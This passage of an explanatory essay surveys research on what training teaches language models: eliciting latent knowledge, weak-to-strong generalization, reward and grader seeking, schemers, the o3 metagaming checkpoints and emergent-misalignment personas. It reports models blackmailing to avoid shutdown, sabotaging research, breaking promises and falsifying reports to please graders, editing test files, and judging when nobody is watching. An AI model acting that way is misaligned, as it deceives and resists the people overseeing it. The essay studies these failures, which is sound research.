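The best-known analysis of this threat is *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), which describes a hypothetical AI that guards a diamond in a vault. A network called the predictor takes a plan and predicts what the vault's camera will show. Some plans let a thief swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, so that the footage looks fine. The predictor must represent the tampering somehow, or it could not have predicted the footage. The developers therefore add a reporter, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in the vault. They train it on scenes simple enough for people to know the answers.

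Two reporters would get every training question right. The *direct translator* answers by translating what the predictor represents into human terms. The *human simulator* answers with what a person watching the footage would conclude. They disagree only when the tampering is too clever for people to notice. The direct translator corresponds to the intended task, applied to question answering, and the human simulator to a version of rater approval.

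Christiano and colleagues give several reasons why the simulator may be easier to learn. Any mistake in the human labels favors it. It needs only a model of how people reason, which has a fixed size, while the translator grows with the predictor. If the predictor represents the world as atoms, for example, the translator has to specify which arrangements of atoms count as a diamond. The predictor probably models people already, so the reporter may be able to reuse that part, although the simulator could be easier to learn even without this reuse.

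They then go through possible remedies and look for a way each could fail:

| Remedy | Why it might favor the translator | Objection |
|---|---|---|
| Have the person who planned the tampering label the footage | The planner knows about tricks that an observer would miss | A reporter can simulate someone who checks for every trick people could think of, and miss the rest |
| Use AI assistants to improve people's understanding first | People can then label harder scenes correctly | Gradient descent may acquire some knowledge more cheaply than people can come to understand it |
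| Search for the world model that predicts best, and have people adopt it | People would then know what the predictor knows | That model may have no concept of a diamond, so people couldn't use it to label scenes |
| Penalize complexity | The translator needs definitions of concepts but no model of human reasoning | With a large enough predictor, translation is the more complex of the two |
| Penalize computation | The translator can look up what the predictor has already worked out | Simulating a person may be cheap on the training scenes |
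| Penalize reliance on the last things the predictor computes | The simulator needs the finished footage | It may be clear early on that nobody will notice a theft |
| Penalize reporters that work with many predictors | A translator fits the details of one predictor | A simulator can memorize its predictor and give nonsense answers with any other |
| Penalize inconsistent answers across scenes | A simulator reports tampering only where people can see it | A simulator may learn to look consistent |

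A later proposal was to reward reporters whose answers vary more. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* gives the objection that a reporter could use the predictor's state as a random seed to pick among stories that a person would find plausible.

The objections in the table show that each remedy could fail, not that it will. Christiano and colleagues reject a strategy if they can describe any plausible world in which it fails, yet they find it plausible at first sight that plain training on easy questions yields the translator. Their hardest cases also involve a predictor whose concepts are very unlike ours. A language model learned its medicine from human writing, so translating what it knows about flu should be easy. But it also learned from that writing what patients and raters believe, so simulating them should be easy too. For today's medical assistants, I therefore expect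 the size argument to favor neither much, and the outcome to depend more on which concept the prompts and answers evoke.

Christiano and colleagues worry less about labeling mistakes than about this choice between equally good fits. If the prior favors the translator, the model can still learn it despite a few labeling errors, and developers have ways to limit those errors. They can penalize only answers that a person confidently judges worse than an alternative. They can also have an AI critic point out what the person may have missed, or recheck the few examples that most strongly push the model toward the simulator.

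### Weak-to-strong generalization

In 2023, researchers at OpenAI turned the question into an experiment. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, replaced the fallible human with a small model. They fine-tuned the small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and fine-tuned a much larger model on those labels, mistakes included. For comparison they also fine-tuned the large model on correct labels, which gave a ceiling. Their measure was the share of the performance gap that the student recovered:

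$$\text{PGR}=\frac{\text{student}-\text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{supervisor}}.$$

A student that only imitates its supervisor scores 0, and one that does as well as if it had seen correct labels scores 1.

Students almost always outperformed their supervisors. On 22 language benchmarks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when a model at the level of GPT-2 supplied the labels. On the task closest to rater approval, predicting which ChatGPT reply people prefer, students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap. Another experiment added a training term that rewards the student for confidence in its own predictions, even where they contradict the labels. With the weakest supervisor and the strongest student, this raised the median recovery on the language benchmarks from about 25% to nearly 80%.

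The students also copied some of the supervisor's mistakes. Their rate of agreement with the supervisor was often higher than the supervisor's accuracy, and when the gap between the models was large, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell within the first pass through the data. Burns and colleagues note that plain training on unlimited data should end in perfect imitation of the supervisor. But larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's errors than smaller ones did, despite having more capacity to copy them.

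That last finding appears to support the intended task, but it may not hold when the errors are human. GPT-4 had little reason to learn the patterns in a small model's mistakes during pretraining, but it had good reason to learn those in human mistakes. Burns and colleagues warn that imitating people may be easy for future models. The pretraining data of their student models may also have included similar tasks with good answers.

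Theorists have since tried to explain why a student model becomes more accurate than the labels it learns from. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) groups the usual assumptions into three: the student has more capacity than the teacher, is more heavily regularized (discouraged from fitting every detail), or stops training before it learns the errors. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) also recommends against training for too long. None of these mechanisms requires the student to understand what the developer meant. They slow the copying of errors, and stopping early no longer protects the student if training continues.

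Results are worse on unfamiliar inputs. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) found that with plain training on weak labels, the strong model often did worse than its supervisors when the data changed. Their remedy learns how much weight to give each of several supervisors, and it beat other methods by over 30% on out-of-distribution tasks. *Trust Functions* (2026) describes a related approach that uses a network's internal activity to estimate which weak labels are correct.

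The largest recent gain came from AI agents. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked nine Claude agents to find ways to train a 4-billion-parameter model with labels from a model an eighth its size. On chat preferences, two of the human researchers spent a week tuning earlier methods and recovered 23% of the gap. The agents' best method recovered 97%, on test data that included unfamiliar sources. The researchers also caught agents cherry-picking random seeds, so transfer to new tasks is the better test. The best method transferred to math and code, while another transferred only to math.

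One of the agents' methods closely resembles the "intended task plus noise" explanation. It estimates how often the weak labeler errs on each kind of example, then uses Bayes' rule to combine the label with the strong model's own prediction, which serves as the prior. This recovered 78% of the gap on the chat data. When the researchers tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with production data, it gained half a point, within the noise. A prior helps only if training can draw on it, and here the base model's own preferences were too weak to correct the labels. The researchers suspect that their way of eliciting those preferences was too crude.

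### Advice about other people's dilemmas

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* measured whether models got answers right. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studied whether good conduct carries over to situations unlike the training data. Earlier Claude models had sometimes behaved badly in fictional tests. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved an average of 22% of the time across three such tests, in which it could blackmail an engineer to avoid a shutdown, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

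The researchers first trained it on about 10,000 transcripts of an AI declining similar temptations, which cut the rate only to 15%. Choosing transcripts by their score from the preference model Anthropic used in training did even worse. The researchers then generated new responses that also declined but reasoned openly about ethics, and the rate fell to about 3%. With nearly three times as much of this data, it fell to about 1%. However, training on cases like the test did not reduce misbehavior in separate automated audits.

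In another dataset, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives advice, so the AI doesn't face the dilemma itself. Training on three million tokens of this advice matched the result of training on 85 million tokens of test-like cases, and the model also did better on the audits. The quality of the advice mattered a lot. The misbehavior rate was 19% when the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should think and act.

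The model may have learned a principle, roughly that a good goal doesn't justify blackmail or sabotage. It could not have copied the right action from the advice data, which never showed an AI in that position. The two sets of test-like transcripts also support this explanation, since the AI declined in both and only the reasoning differed.

Other results in the same study suggest that the model learned a character. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more in a sabotage test when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude, which would be odd if it had learned a principle about sabotage. Training on fictional stories about well-behaved AIs reduced misbehavior, although the stories were not about blackmail or the other test situations. In another experiment, training on such stories and a large set of documents about the constitution cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. After training on documents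 about the constitution, models gave different answers about what "Claude" believes and what "you" believe, as if they had learned facts about a character without fully becoming it.

The advice data can't show whether the model learned a principle or a character, because good advice is also evidence of the adviser's character. Someone who advises a stranger against fraud is more likely to be honest at work, and the researchers had rewritten the answers to fit a document that describes Claude's character as well as its principles. Giving the AI other names after the advice training would help distinguish the two, because a principle should hold under any ordinary name, while a character tied to Claude should fade. In either case, the developer got much of what it meant to teach, since it wanted good conduct well beyond the examples.

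The result is weak evidence about training in which bad conduct scores well. Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to exploit flawed scoring when training rewards it. In such training, a model with the intended motivations also may not earn the highest reward, which further weakens the case that the model learns the intended task.

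## The case that the model learns what gets approved

Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behavior scores well, even when the score disagrees with what the developer intended. A model could learn a separate habit to exploit each kind of mistake graders make, but the single rule of working out what the grader will like and doing it covers them all. That rule also works on new tasks with new graders. By 2022 the researcher Ajeya Cotra had warned that training could produce a "sycophant", a model that simply wants its overseers' approval, as opposed to a "schemer", which seeks their approval to further some other goal.

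### How rewards select motivations

Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris developed this argument into the behavioral selection model in December 2025. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) call it the clearest discussion they have seen of how AI systems generalize at the level of behavior.

Its basic unit is a cognitive pattern, a computation inside the network that affects what the model does. In the medical example, one pattern might make the model more likely to name a drug whenever a patient asks for one. A pattern has a lot of influence if removing it would greatly change the model's answers in many situations. Training changes this influence step by step, because making high-scoring answers more probable strengthens the computations that produced them. If raters like the answer that names an antibiotic for flu,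 the drug-naming pattern gains influence.

A motivation is a pattern that favors whatever actions the model expects to bring about some result. The word summarizes how a model behaves and doesn't imply that anything in the network resembles a desire.

To predict which motivations training will favor, Mallen and Shlegeris draw a graph of causes. Their example is a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests its program passes plus a reward model's score. In simplified form, the graph is

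$$\text{action}\to\text{tests passed, reward-model score}\to\text{reward}\to\text{influence in deployment}\to\text{long-term effects}.$$

Motivations can be compared by how much the actions they favor would raise the reward, since a higher reward gives a motivation more influence over the model. If a faulty test rejects a correct program, a model that aims to write correct code loses that point, while a model that aims at reward gets it. Flawed scoring therefore puts the intended motivation at a disadvantage, which is small if one test in ten thousand is wrong and large if many are.

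Three families of motivation earn the most reward in this graph:

- *Fitness-seekers* aim at influence in deployment, or at something that leads to it almost directly, such as reward.
- *Schemers* aim at something that influence in deployment would help them get, such as long-term power. They pursue reward in training as a means to it.
- *Kludges* are collections of narrower motivations that together earn as much reward. A medical kludge might combine a habit of naming drugs on request with a habit of writing long answers and another of reassuring worried parents.

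A model that learns to seek rater approval is a fitness-seeker. *Fitness-Seekers*, an essay from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risks of misaligned AI, includes in this family models that pursue "the score the reward-model would assign" as well as models that pursue the literal reward. All three families give approved answers in training, but a kludge trained by a rater who liked long answers would keep writing them for a new rater who wanted short ones, while a fitness-seeker that knew the new rater's taste would shorten them.

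The essay also helps predict how a model would respond to the request to check twelve medicines when no one will score the answer. Some fitness-seekers would act as if they were in training no matter how strong the evidence against it, so they would check all 66 pairs. Others would care less about approval the surer they were that no one was scoring, so their answer would depend on their other motivations. Training somewhat favors the first kind, because the second would slack off whenever it mistook a training task for real use. That pressure is weak if training tasks never look convincingly like real use.

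### What decides among equally rewarded motivations

When several motivations all earn the maximum reward, reward does not determine which one the model learns, just as low loss does not determine which explanation it learns when several fit the data. In the behavioral selection model, the motivation learned then depends on "implicit priors", a catch-all term for influences other than reward.

| Consideration | What it favors |
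|---|---|
| Training strengthens a general goal in every environment, but a narrow habit only where it applies | Fitness-seekers and schemers over kludges |
| A schemer's reasoning from its long-term goal to approval makes no difference in training and may wither | Fitness-seekers over schemers |
| A great many long-term goals would lead to scheming | Schemers over fitness-seekers |
| A ready-made habit is faster than reasoning about a grader | Kludges |
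| Developers describe the behavior they want, and human writing is full of examples of it | The intended motivation |

These considerations vary in strength. Critics of the counting argument for schemers point out that the number of possible goals means little unless we know roughly how likely a network is to learn each one. The argument from generality is the most important for rater approval, and it depends on how varied training is. If a developer uses only a handful of scoring methods, the model could do well by learning one habit for each, but if training keeps adding new kinds of tasks and the model can usually guess what will score well, it keeps being rewarded for guessing.

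Training can produce a motivation that gets slightly less than the maximum reward if its prior is high enough. Mallen and Shlegeris compare their account to Bayesian inference for this reason, and they expect even dangerously capable models to fall short of the most rewarded behavior.

### A planted objective

Rater approval is a serious candidate only if a network can learn approval as a single concept. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*. They trained a model on synthetic documents about 52 invented flaws in reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit 47 of the flaws, and the finished model also exploited the other five.

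Learning 47 separate habits would not explain this behavior. The model combined what it had learned from the documents about which features reward models score highly with its training to produce some of those features. In the same way, a medical model that had learned to seek approval could use what it learned in pretraining about patients' beliefs to please raters on questions it was not trained on.

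The experiment does not show how often ordinary training produces such a model, because the researchers deliberately trained the model to have this objective. They described the flaws to the model and rewarded it for exploiting nearly all of them. The result also fits a persona explanation in which the model plays an AI that panders to its graders.

### What happened to o3

*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) reports evidence from a more ordinary training run. OpenAI had trained its reasoning model o3 with a long stretch of reinforcement learning aimed only at capability, before any safety training, and had kept checkpoints. The paper examines the checkpoints' chains of thought, the text in which such a model reasons before it answers. As training went on, the model reasoned more about graders, rewards and monitors that the task had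 not mentioned. On alignment tests, the share of samples in which it wrote that it was probably in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the run had not trained it on such tests.

A model can think about its grader without acting to please it. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, therefore changed what a checkpoint believed the grader wanted, then checked whether its behavior changed to match. They could not just state the grader's wishes in the prompt, because capable models suspect that such a prompt is a test. When a prompt said that the grader and the user wanted different things, for example, GPT-5.5 treated it as a test and sided with the user.

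The researchers instead fine-tuned two copies of each checkpoint on synthetic memos, articles and style guides, with about 4,600 documents for each party's preference. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded list comprehensions, a compact way to build lists in Python, while users preferred ordinary loops. The other copy's documents reversed the two preferences. The opposition matters because a model that learned only the grader's taste might infer that users share it, and then follow it for the users' sake. If $R(G_f,D_{\neg f})$ is how often the model uses style $f$ when the grader $G$ wants $f$ and the other party $D$ wants the opposite, the measure is

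$$R(G_f,D_{\neg f})-R(G_{\neg f},D_f).$$

A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader.

Højmark and colleagues first tried this method on models they had trained to please a known party. On short Python problems, it identified the right party each time, with a gap of 81 percentage points between grader and user for the model trained to please graders. On three other sets of tasks, it wrongly showed the model trained to please users slightly favoring the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training of that model, but the error leaves some doubt about whether small gaps are reliable.

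They tested four checkpoints of o3 on 14 sets of coding tasks. On average, the grader's influence on the model grew during training relative to that of every other party: users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented EU law. The relative influence of those three changed little. The growth was clear on short Python problems, but results were mixed on two other main sets of tasks.

The researchers then replaced coding style with honesty. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a file-editing tool, although it needed the tool to finish the job. The documents set the grader against OpenAI's leadership, and the model broke its promise at these rates:

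| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants finishing |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

An honest persona would keep its promise in both columns. A model that did what its developer wanted would break the promise more often in the second column than in the first. The late checkpoint did neither, and behaved as the rater-approval explanation predicts. In a second task, which tempted the model to falsify reports, the late checkpoint again changed its behavior much more than the early one.

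This is the best evidence so far that ordinary reinforcement learning can teach approval as a general target. But it comes from one training run, mostly on short programming tasks, and the checkpoints had no safety training. The documents may also have made one party more persuasive than another, which could distort the size of a gap. Højmark and colleagues point out that this cannot explain a change between checkpoints.

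Schoen and Nitishinskaya found that successful reward hacking, meaning scoring well by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task, stayed very rare in this part of training. The model's growing attention to graders therefore probably did not come mainly from exploiting their mistakes. Working out what a grader wants can also help when the grader is right, since tasks are often unclear. They also found no sign of the malicious persona that other researchers have linked to emergent misalignment, so such a persona did not appear to cause the checkpoints' bad behavior.

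Training that rewards hacking strengthens the effect. Redwood Research had trained two open models on coding tasks, and both learned to pass by editing the test files. Højmark and colleagues found that the average gap in the grader's favor on list style was 86 points for the gpt-oss-120b model trained this way, compared with 33 for the original model. For Kimi K2.5, the gap was 15 points, compared with 2 for the original. The study's documents never mentioned editing test files, so a habit of editing them would not explain the change. *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* reports a related result: a model fine-tuned on hacks that did minor harm succeeded at hacks that did serious harm 78% of the time, up from 28% before, although all the tasks were synthetic and similar in structure.

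### Habits or pursuit

The evidence that models pursue approval in general is weaker in everyday use. *Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, an essay on current assistants, distinguishes "reward-instilled reflexes" from "flexible reward-pursuit". Its main example is Claude Opus overstating how well its work has gone. When prompted, the model readily acknowledges that the user dislikes this, but it does it anyway. A model that was trying to satisfy the user, or even to fool a careless judge, would adapt. The essay attributes such faults to habits that were rewarded in training and no longer serve any purpose.

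The essay's writer accepts that models adapt to what they think a grader wants in experiments like those of Højmark and colleagues. A researcher who works on metagaming replies that models often hack in everyday coding too, and that the essay relies too much on personal experience. Both views can hold if the same model pursues approval on tasks that resemble its training and follows habits elsewhere. Højmark and colleagues allow for this, since they treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a particular kind of input. Explicit reasoning about graders also seems uncommon in real use. OpenAI reviewers confirmed metagaming in about 0.01% of a sample of internal conversations with Codex, its coding agent, and in about 0.03% of the assistant's turns in a sample from ChatGPT. These figures exclude any reasoning the model did not write down.

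Another commenter suggests that the two settings might differ because of how easily a model can guess what earns the reward. On a coding task with visible tests, it can guess this exactly. When a grader applies a long rubric to a realistic request, the criteria are harder to guess, and the easiest way to score well may be to do what the user wants.

### Does more reinforcement learning wash out the prior?

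With a KL penalty, reward does not completely override what the model learned in pretraining, even if scoring is flawed and training is long. This is because the optimum multiplies the model's starting probabilities by a factor that depends on the score. Longer training brings the model closer to that optimum without changing it.

Barzdukas and colleagues study what happens without the penalty. They treat the model as a mixture of fixed policies, where each policy is a way of responding to every prompt. Let $w_i$ be the weight of policy $i$, $r_i$ its average reward in training and $\bar r$ the average reward of the whole mixture. If training follows the gradient of the average reward, the weights change so that

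$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{w_i}{w_j}=w_i(r_i-\bar r)-w_j(r_j-\bar r).$$

The researchers prove that every policy with less than the maximum reward eventually loses all its weight. In this simple setting, if rater approval scored better than the intended task and had some weight at the start, enough training on flawed scores would eliminate the intended task, however high its prior.

The result is different when two policies tie for the maximum reward $r^*$. The right-hand side becomes $(w_i-w_j)(r^*-\bar r)$, which is positive if policy $i$ is ahead and some worse policy still has weight. Training therefore widens the lead that policy $i$ had from the prior, so when scoring is clean, more reinforcement learning can make the prior matter more. Suppose the intended task starts with a weight of 0.2, rater approval with 0.1 and a useless policy with 0.7. The first two always earn a reward of 1, and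 the useless policy earns 0. When the useless policy's weight has fallen to 1%, the odds between the other two have grown from 2:1 to about 14:1, whereas Bayes' rule would have left them at 2:1.

Barzdukas and colleagues also built small language models that approximated such mixtures and trained them with rewards. The policy that earned the most reward came to dominate, and the models adopted its behavior on other tasks too, even where that behavior was bad. They describe their setup as deliberately artificial. Training a real model can change the policies themselves as well as how much weight each one gets.

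Even where flawed scoring favors approval, a model may never try the hack that would earn the extra reward, and reinforcement learning can strengthen only what the model does. If a hack has a probability of one in a billion per answer, a run that samples ten million answers has about a 1% chance of ever producing it. Many current models probably finish training without discovering hacks that would have earned more reward. A model that loses reward for a crude hack early on may also never try a subtler one that would have worked. Models become more likely to find hacks as they get better at reasoning about how graders work, because they can then look for them on purpose.

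Developers also choose among trained models. Before releasing a model, they run held-out tests, read its chains of thought and try it out, and they may retrain it if it behaves badly. A model that hacks whenever hacking raises its reward will do well in training but badly in these checks. Good checks favor models with the intended motivation, but also schemers and models that seek influence in deployment, which have their own reasons to behave well when developers are looking. If developers keep adjusting training until a test looks good, they are in effect training the model to pass that test.

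Schoen and Nitishinskaya compared the late checkpoint with the released o3, which had been through safety training. In a test that pushes the model to falsify logs, the rate of misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%, and explicit metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7%. On an impossible coding task, metagaming fell only from 62.1% to 58.3%. The researchers do not yet know whether the released model falsifies fewer logs for the right reasons or has stopped writing down its reasoning about graders.

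### Honest tests

One way to distinguish approval-seeking from the other explanations is to make approval conflict openly with good conduct. In an honest test, developers offer a model high reward for doing something they don't want it to do, and they deliver the reward if it does. In one version, they give the model control of its own weights and training inside an isolated container and see whether it sets its reward to the maximum.

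| What the model learned | Expected response if it trusts the offer |
|---|---|
| Intended task | Declines |
| Honest persona | Declines |
| Seeking reward for the current task | Accepts, even if it expects retraining afterward |
| Seeking influence in deployment | Declines, to avoid retraining |
| Scheming | Declines, to keep its chance of long-term power |
| Kludge | Hard to predict, since no trained habit fits |

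Accepting the offer is therefore much more informative than declining it. Even a reward-seeker may decline if it doubts the offer, since it can't be sure that the developers won't interrupt it and train against what it did. Developers can build a reputation for keeping such promises, but Redwood Research warns that this may not be enough.

*A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* describes something close to such a test on o3. The prompt tells the model what kind of number to output, and a separate hint indicates that a different kind will earn reward. The late checkpoint followed the hint more often than the early checkpoint or the released o3 did. It sometimes followed the hint even when the prompt said that exploiting it would be misaligned, or warned that people would read the model's reasoning if it did. It even worked out hints written in Brainfuck, an extremely hard-to-read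 programming language.

Readers of that work disagreed about what it shows. One argued that only a model close to a pure reward-seeker would reveal its misalignment so easily, since a schemer would have hidden it. A researcher involved in the work replied that the model had often concluded in its reasoning that nobody would catch it, or that the hint was what the developers really wanted. In one case it dismissed the warning about human review as a bluff. It had also had no safety training, so it had little reason to expect bad consequences from looking misaligned. If that is right, the test shows that the model is strongly drawn to reward, but not whether it wants reward for its own sake.

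Højmark and colleagues avoid the problem of trust by putting claims about rewards in training documents instead of the prompt. But those claims are false, so the method works only as long as models don't detect that they were planted.

Acting on the results of honest tests can also make later tests less reliable. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* points out that if developers withdraw every model that accepts the reward, they select for models that decline it, including reward-seekers that distrust the offer and models that have come to want deployment. The effect could be large if developers run the tests throughout training and change the incentives whenever a model fails.

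## The case that the model learns a character

People wrote nearly everything in the pretraining data, and what someone writes depends on who they are. Knowing whether a poster on a health forum is a nurse or a crank helps a model predict the next line. A base model must therefore represent many kinds of people, and fine-tuning it on an assistant's answers may mostly select the kind of person who would give them.

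### The persona selection model

Marks and colleagues, who work at the AI company Anthropic, named this idea the persona selection model in February 2026. They say the idea isn't original and credit earlier writers, including Jacob Andreas and the pseudonymous janus in 2022 and nostalgebraist in 2025. They illustrate it with a story that the base model of Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued, in which a man gives a former colleague a lukewarm reference because he secretly wants the job himself. Writing this requires some representation of what he wants and what she doesn't know. They use "persona" to mean a character that a language model has learned to simulate in this way.

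In Marks and colleagues' account, pretraining gives the model a probability distribution over personas. Some of that distribution concerns the Assistant, the character who speaks in the assistant's half of a chat. The Assistant might be helpful, rude or manipulative, and fine-tuning updates the probabilities, with each training example as evidence. For a prompt $x$ and answer $y$, they ask, "What sort of character would say y in response to x?" One can then predict what the finished model will do in a new situation by asking what the Assistant would do.

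A developer checking training data would more naturally ask whether $y$ is the answer it wants, and the two questions can lead to different choices. Suppose an assistant should keep its system prompt confidential. It could deny having one or say that it can't disclose it. Both replies keep the secret, but the first is a lie, so training on it should produce an Assistant more willing to lie about other things. The same reasoning supports inoculation prompting, in which developers add a request for the unwanted behavior to the training prompt so that the behavior reveals less about the Assistant's character. In the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the developer Reflection cites the persona idea as a reason to train its model to keep its identity as a helpful assistant when users try to change that identity.

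Marks and colleagues do not claim that character explains everything. Fine-tuning can also teach new skills, such as the syntax for using a software tool, which no character in the pretraining data knew. The Assistant also doesn't have to be one consistent person, because fine-tuning leaves a distribution over characters, which the conversation can shift further. A prompt that shows an assistant complying with a series of harmful requests is overwhelming evidence that this assistant complies with everything, which would explain why such prompts can defeat a model's safety training. Sometimes the model stops simulating the Assistant altogether. When users asked chatbots to repeat one word many times, the output eventually turned into text resembling pretraining data.

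### The insecure-code experiment

The best-known evidence is the original emergent misalignment experiment, which Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues published in February 2025. Evans describes the design in 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*. In each training example, a user who seems to know little about programming asks for code and receives an answer with an undisclosed security hole. After fine-tuning on these examples, GPT-4o sometimes suggested that bored users take sleeping pills, and it chose leading Nazis as guests for an imaginary dinner party. People who heard only a description of the setup did not expect this result.

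The researchers then changed the data to find the cause. When they removed the security holes and kept nearly everything else the same, the broad misalignment disappeared, so training on code alone was not enough to cause it. The misalignment also mostly disappeared in the security-class version described earlier, as the persona account predicts.

*Emergent Misalignment* (Evans, 2025) reported that the effect was stronger in GPT-4.1 and also appeared in models that had not yet been trained on human preferences, so fine-tuning on insecure code doesn't work merely by undoing that training. Weaker models showed much less of the effect on this dataset. Evans suggests that they may not understand why the behavior is bad. To see malice in the answers, a model has to notice the security hole and realize that the user didn't ask for it and probably won't spot it.

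Other training data produce the effect too. Evans mentions wrong answers to math questions and, with a much weaker effect, recommendations of notoriously bad films. If the model were inferring a character, we would expect the films to have a weaker effect, because recommending a bad film is poor evidence of malice. Researchers at Anthropic also found broad misalignment in a more realistic setting, where a Claude model learned to cheat on coding tasks during reinforcement learning. When they had it work on a real codebase for safety research, it tried to sabotage the research.

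A model that had learned only the task in the insecure-code data would write insecure code and otherwise behave as before. Rater approval could explain the broader change if the model had learned to please an imagined malicious rater. But the data contained no ratings, and this explanation is less plausible for the 19th-century bird names, because the model would have to be imagining a Victorian rater.

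The persona account also explains how a model can acquire a behavior without any demonstrations of it. Marks and colleagues describe an experiment by Berglund and colleagues, who trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an AI assistant named Pangolin responds in German. When the researchers then told the model to respond as Pangolin, it answered in German. The documents had taught the model a fact about a character, and that fact changed its responses when it played the character.

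One objection is that the account could have explained the opposite result just as well. Most people who write insecure code are careless or untrained, not malicious. If GPT-4o had stayed harmless outside programming, a supporter could have said that it had learned to play an ordinary bad programmer. But ordinary carelessness fits the training set poorly, because every answer in it has a security flaw. Suppose a careless programmer leaves a flaw in three answers out of ten and a saboteur leaves one in every answer. Each flawed answer then favors the saboteur by about 1.74 bits, and 20 in a row favor the saboteur by about 35 bits, enough to overcome prior odds of a billion to one against a saboteur. A programmer who had never heard of security might also make such mistakes every time, so the data are still consistent with an innocent character. The account predicts a rise in malicious answers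 compared with the original model, and the experiment found one. Predictions made in advance would still be more convincing than explanations after the fact.

### Characters inside the network

If fine-tuning selects a character that the model had already learned, researchers should be able to find traces of that character in the network. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Miles Wang and colleagues looked for such traces in GPT-4o using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity down into many "features", each active on only a small share of inputs. Researchers can then guess what a feature represents from the inputs that activate it.

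Several features had become more active in the models with emergent misalignment. The one Wang and colleagues call the "toxic persona" feature controlled the misalignment most strongly. Turning it up made the model's answers more misaligned, and turning it down made them less so. Its activity also predicted whether a model would be misaligned. In pretraining documents, the feature responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. Evans recalls that OpenAI's researchers also found some reasoning models writing in their chains of thought that they needed to adopt a "bad boy persona".

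Wang and colleagues restored a misaligned model's good behavior by fine-tuning it on a few hundred harmless examples. Such a quick repair suggests that the helpful character was still available and that training had only made it less likely to appear. But the repair may be incomplete, since Evans's group found that corrective training can leave the misalignment in place on prompts that resemble the original bad data.

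A second line of work concerns the ordinary Assistant. Anthropic describes a study in which Christina Lu and colleagues asked three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, to play 275 characters, among them an editor, a jester, an oracle and a ghost. For each character $i$, they recorded the network's average activity $\bar a_i$, a long list of numbers. The difference between the Assistant's average and that of the other characters gives a direction,

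$$v=\bar a_{\text{Assistant}}-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bar a_i,$$

which they call the Assistant Axis. Separately, they looked for the direction along which the characters differ most from one another, and it turned out to be nearly the same one. Consultants, analysts and evaluators are at one end, and ghosts, hermits and leviathans are at the other.

Lu and colleagues also extracted the axis from the base versions of some of these models and found it looked very similar. In the base models, it was already associated with therapists, consultants and coaches. Fine-tuning therefore seems to have placed the Assistant among helpful professionals the model had learned about in pretraining. The pretraining data may also have included text about earlier chatbots, so the axis need not come only from descriptions of people.

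The axis affects behavior. Pushing a model's activity away from the Assistant end made it more willing to take on other identities, and some models invented human names and years of professional experience. Pushing it toward the Assistant end reduced harmful replies to 1,100 jailbreak attempts, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. A gentler method, which only stops the activity from leaving its normal range, cut harmful replies by about half without reducing the model's capabilities.

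Models can also move along the axis by themselves. In simulated conversations, they stayed near the Assistant end while helping with code but drifted away from it when users talked about their emotional troubles or pressed them about the nature of AI. In one conversation, Llama gradually became a distressed user's romantic companion and then responded supportively to hints of self-harm. This is worrying for the medical assistant in the running example, because patients are often distressed. A model trained on calm questions about coughs and antibiotics could drift out of character with distressed patients, who most need a careful doctor.

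The axis does not rule out the other explanations. A model that had learned to please its raters would also sound like a consultant, since raters like that style. The toxic persona feature is better evidence for the persona account, because it connects a character from pretraining to a change that fine-tuning caused.

Marks and colleagues warn that interpretability evidence may be biased toward their view. Fine-tuning reuses representations from the base model but also creates some new ones. If the new ones are harder to interpret, researchers will mostly find the reused ones. One study they cite found that fewer than 1% of features were specific to the fine-tuned model, and that these often concerned behavior such as refusing requests. But the study could count only the features its tools could detect, so it doesn't rule out this bias.

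Experiments that intervene on the network are less vulnerable to this problem. As described earlier, researchers eliminated misaligned answers in one model by removing a few directions that already existed before the harmful fine-tuning. If most of the misalignment had come from new mechanisms the researchers couldn't detect, removing the old directions should have left much of it intact.

### Bad advice and bad character

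If a model infers a character from its training data, data with more evidence about character should change the model more. Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, using two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 14B. They had GPT-5 answer questions about health, careers and car maintenance in the voice of each of three characters: an evil one, a sycophantic one and one that confidently makes things up. GPT-5 wrote 6,000 answers per character on each topic. For comparison, the researchers fine-tuned the same models on a dataset of incorrect advice from earlier work on emergent misalignment.

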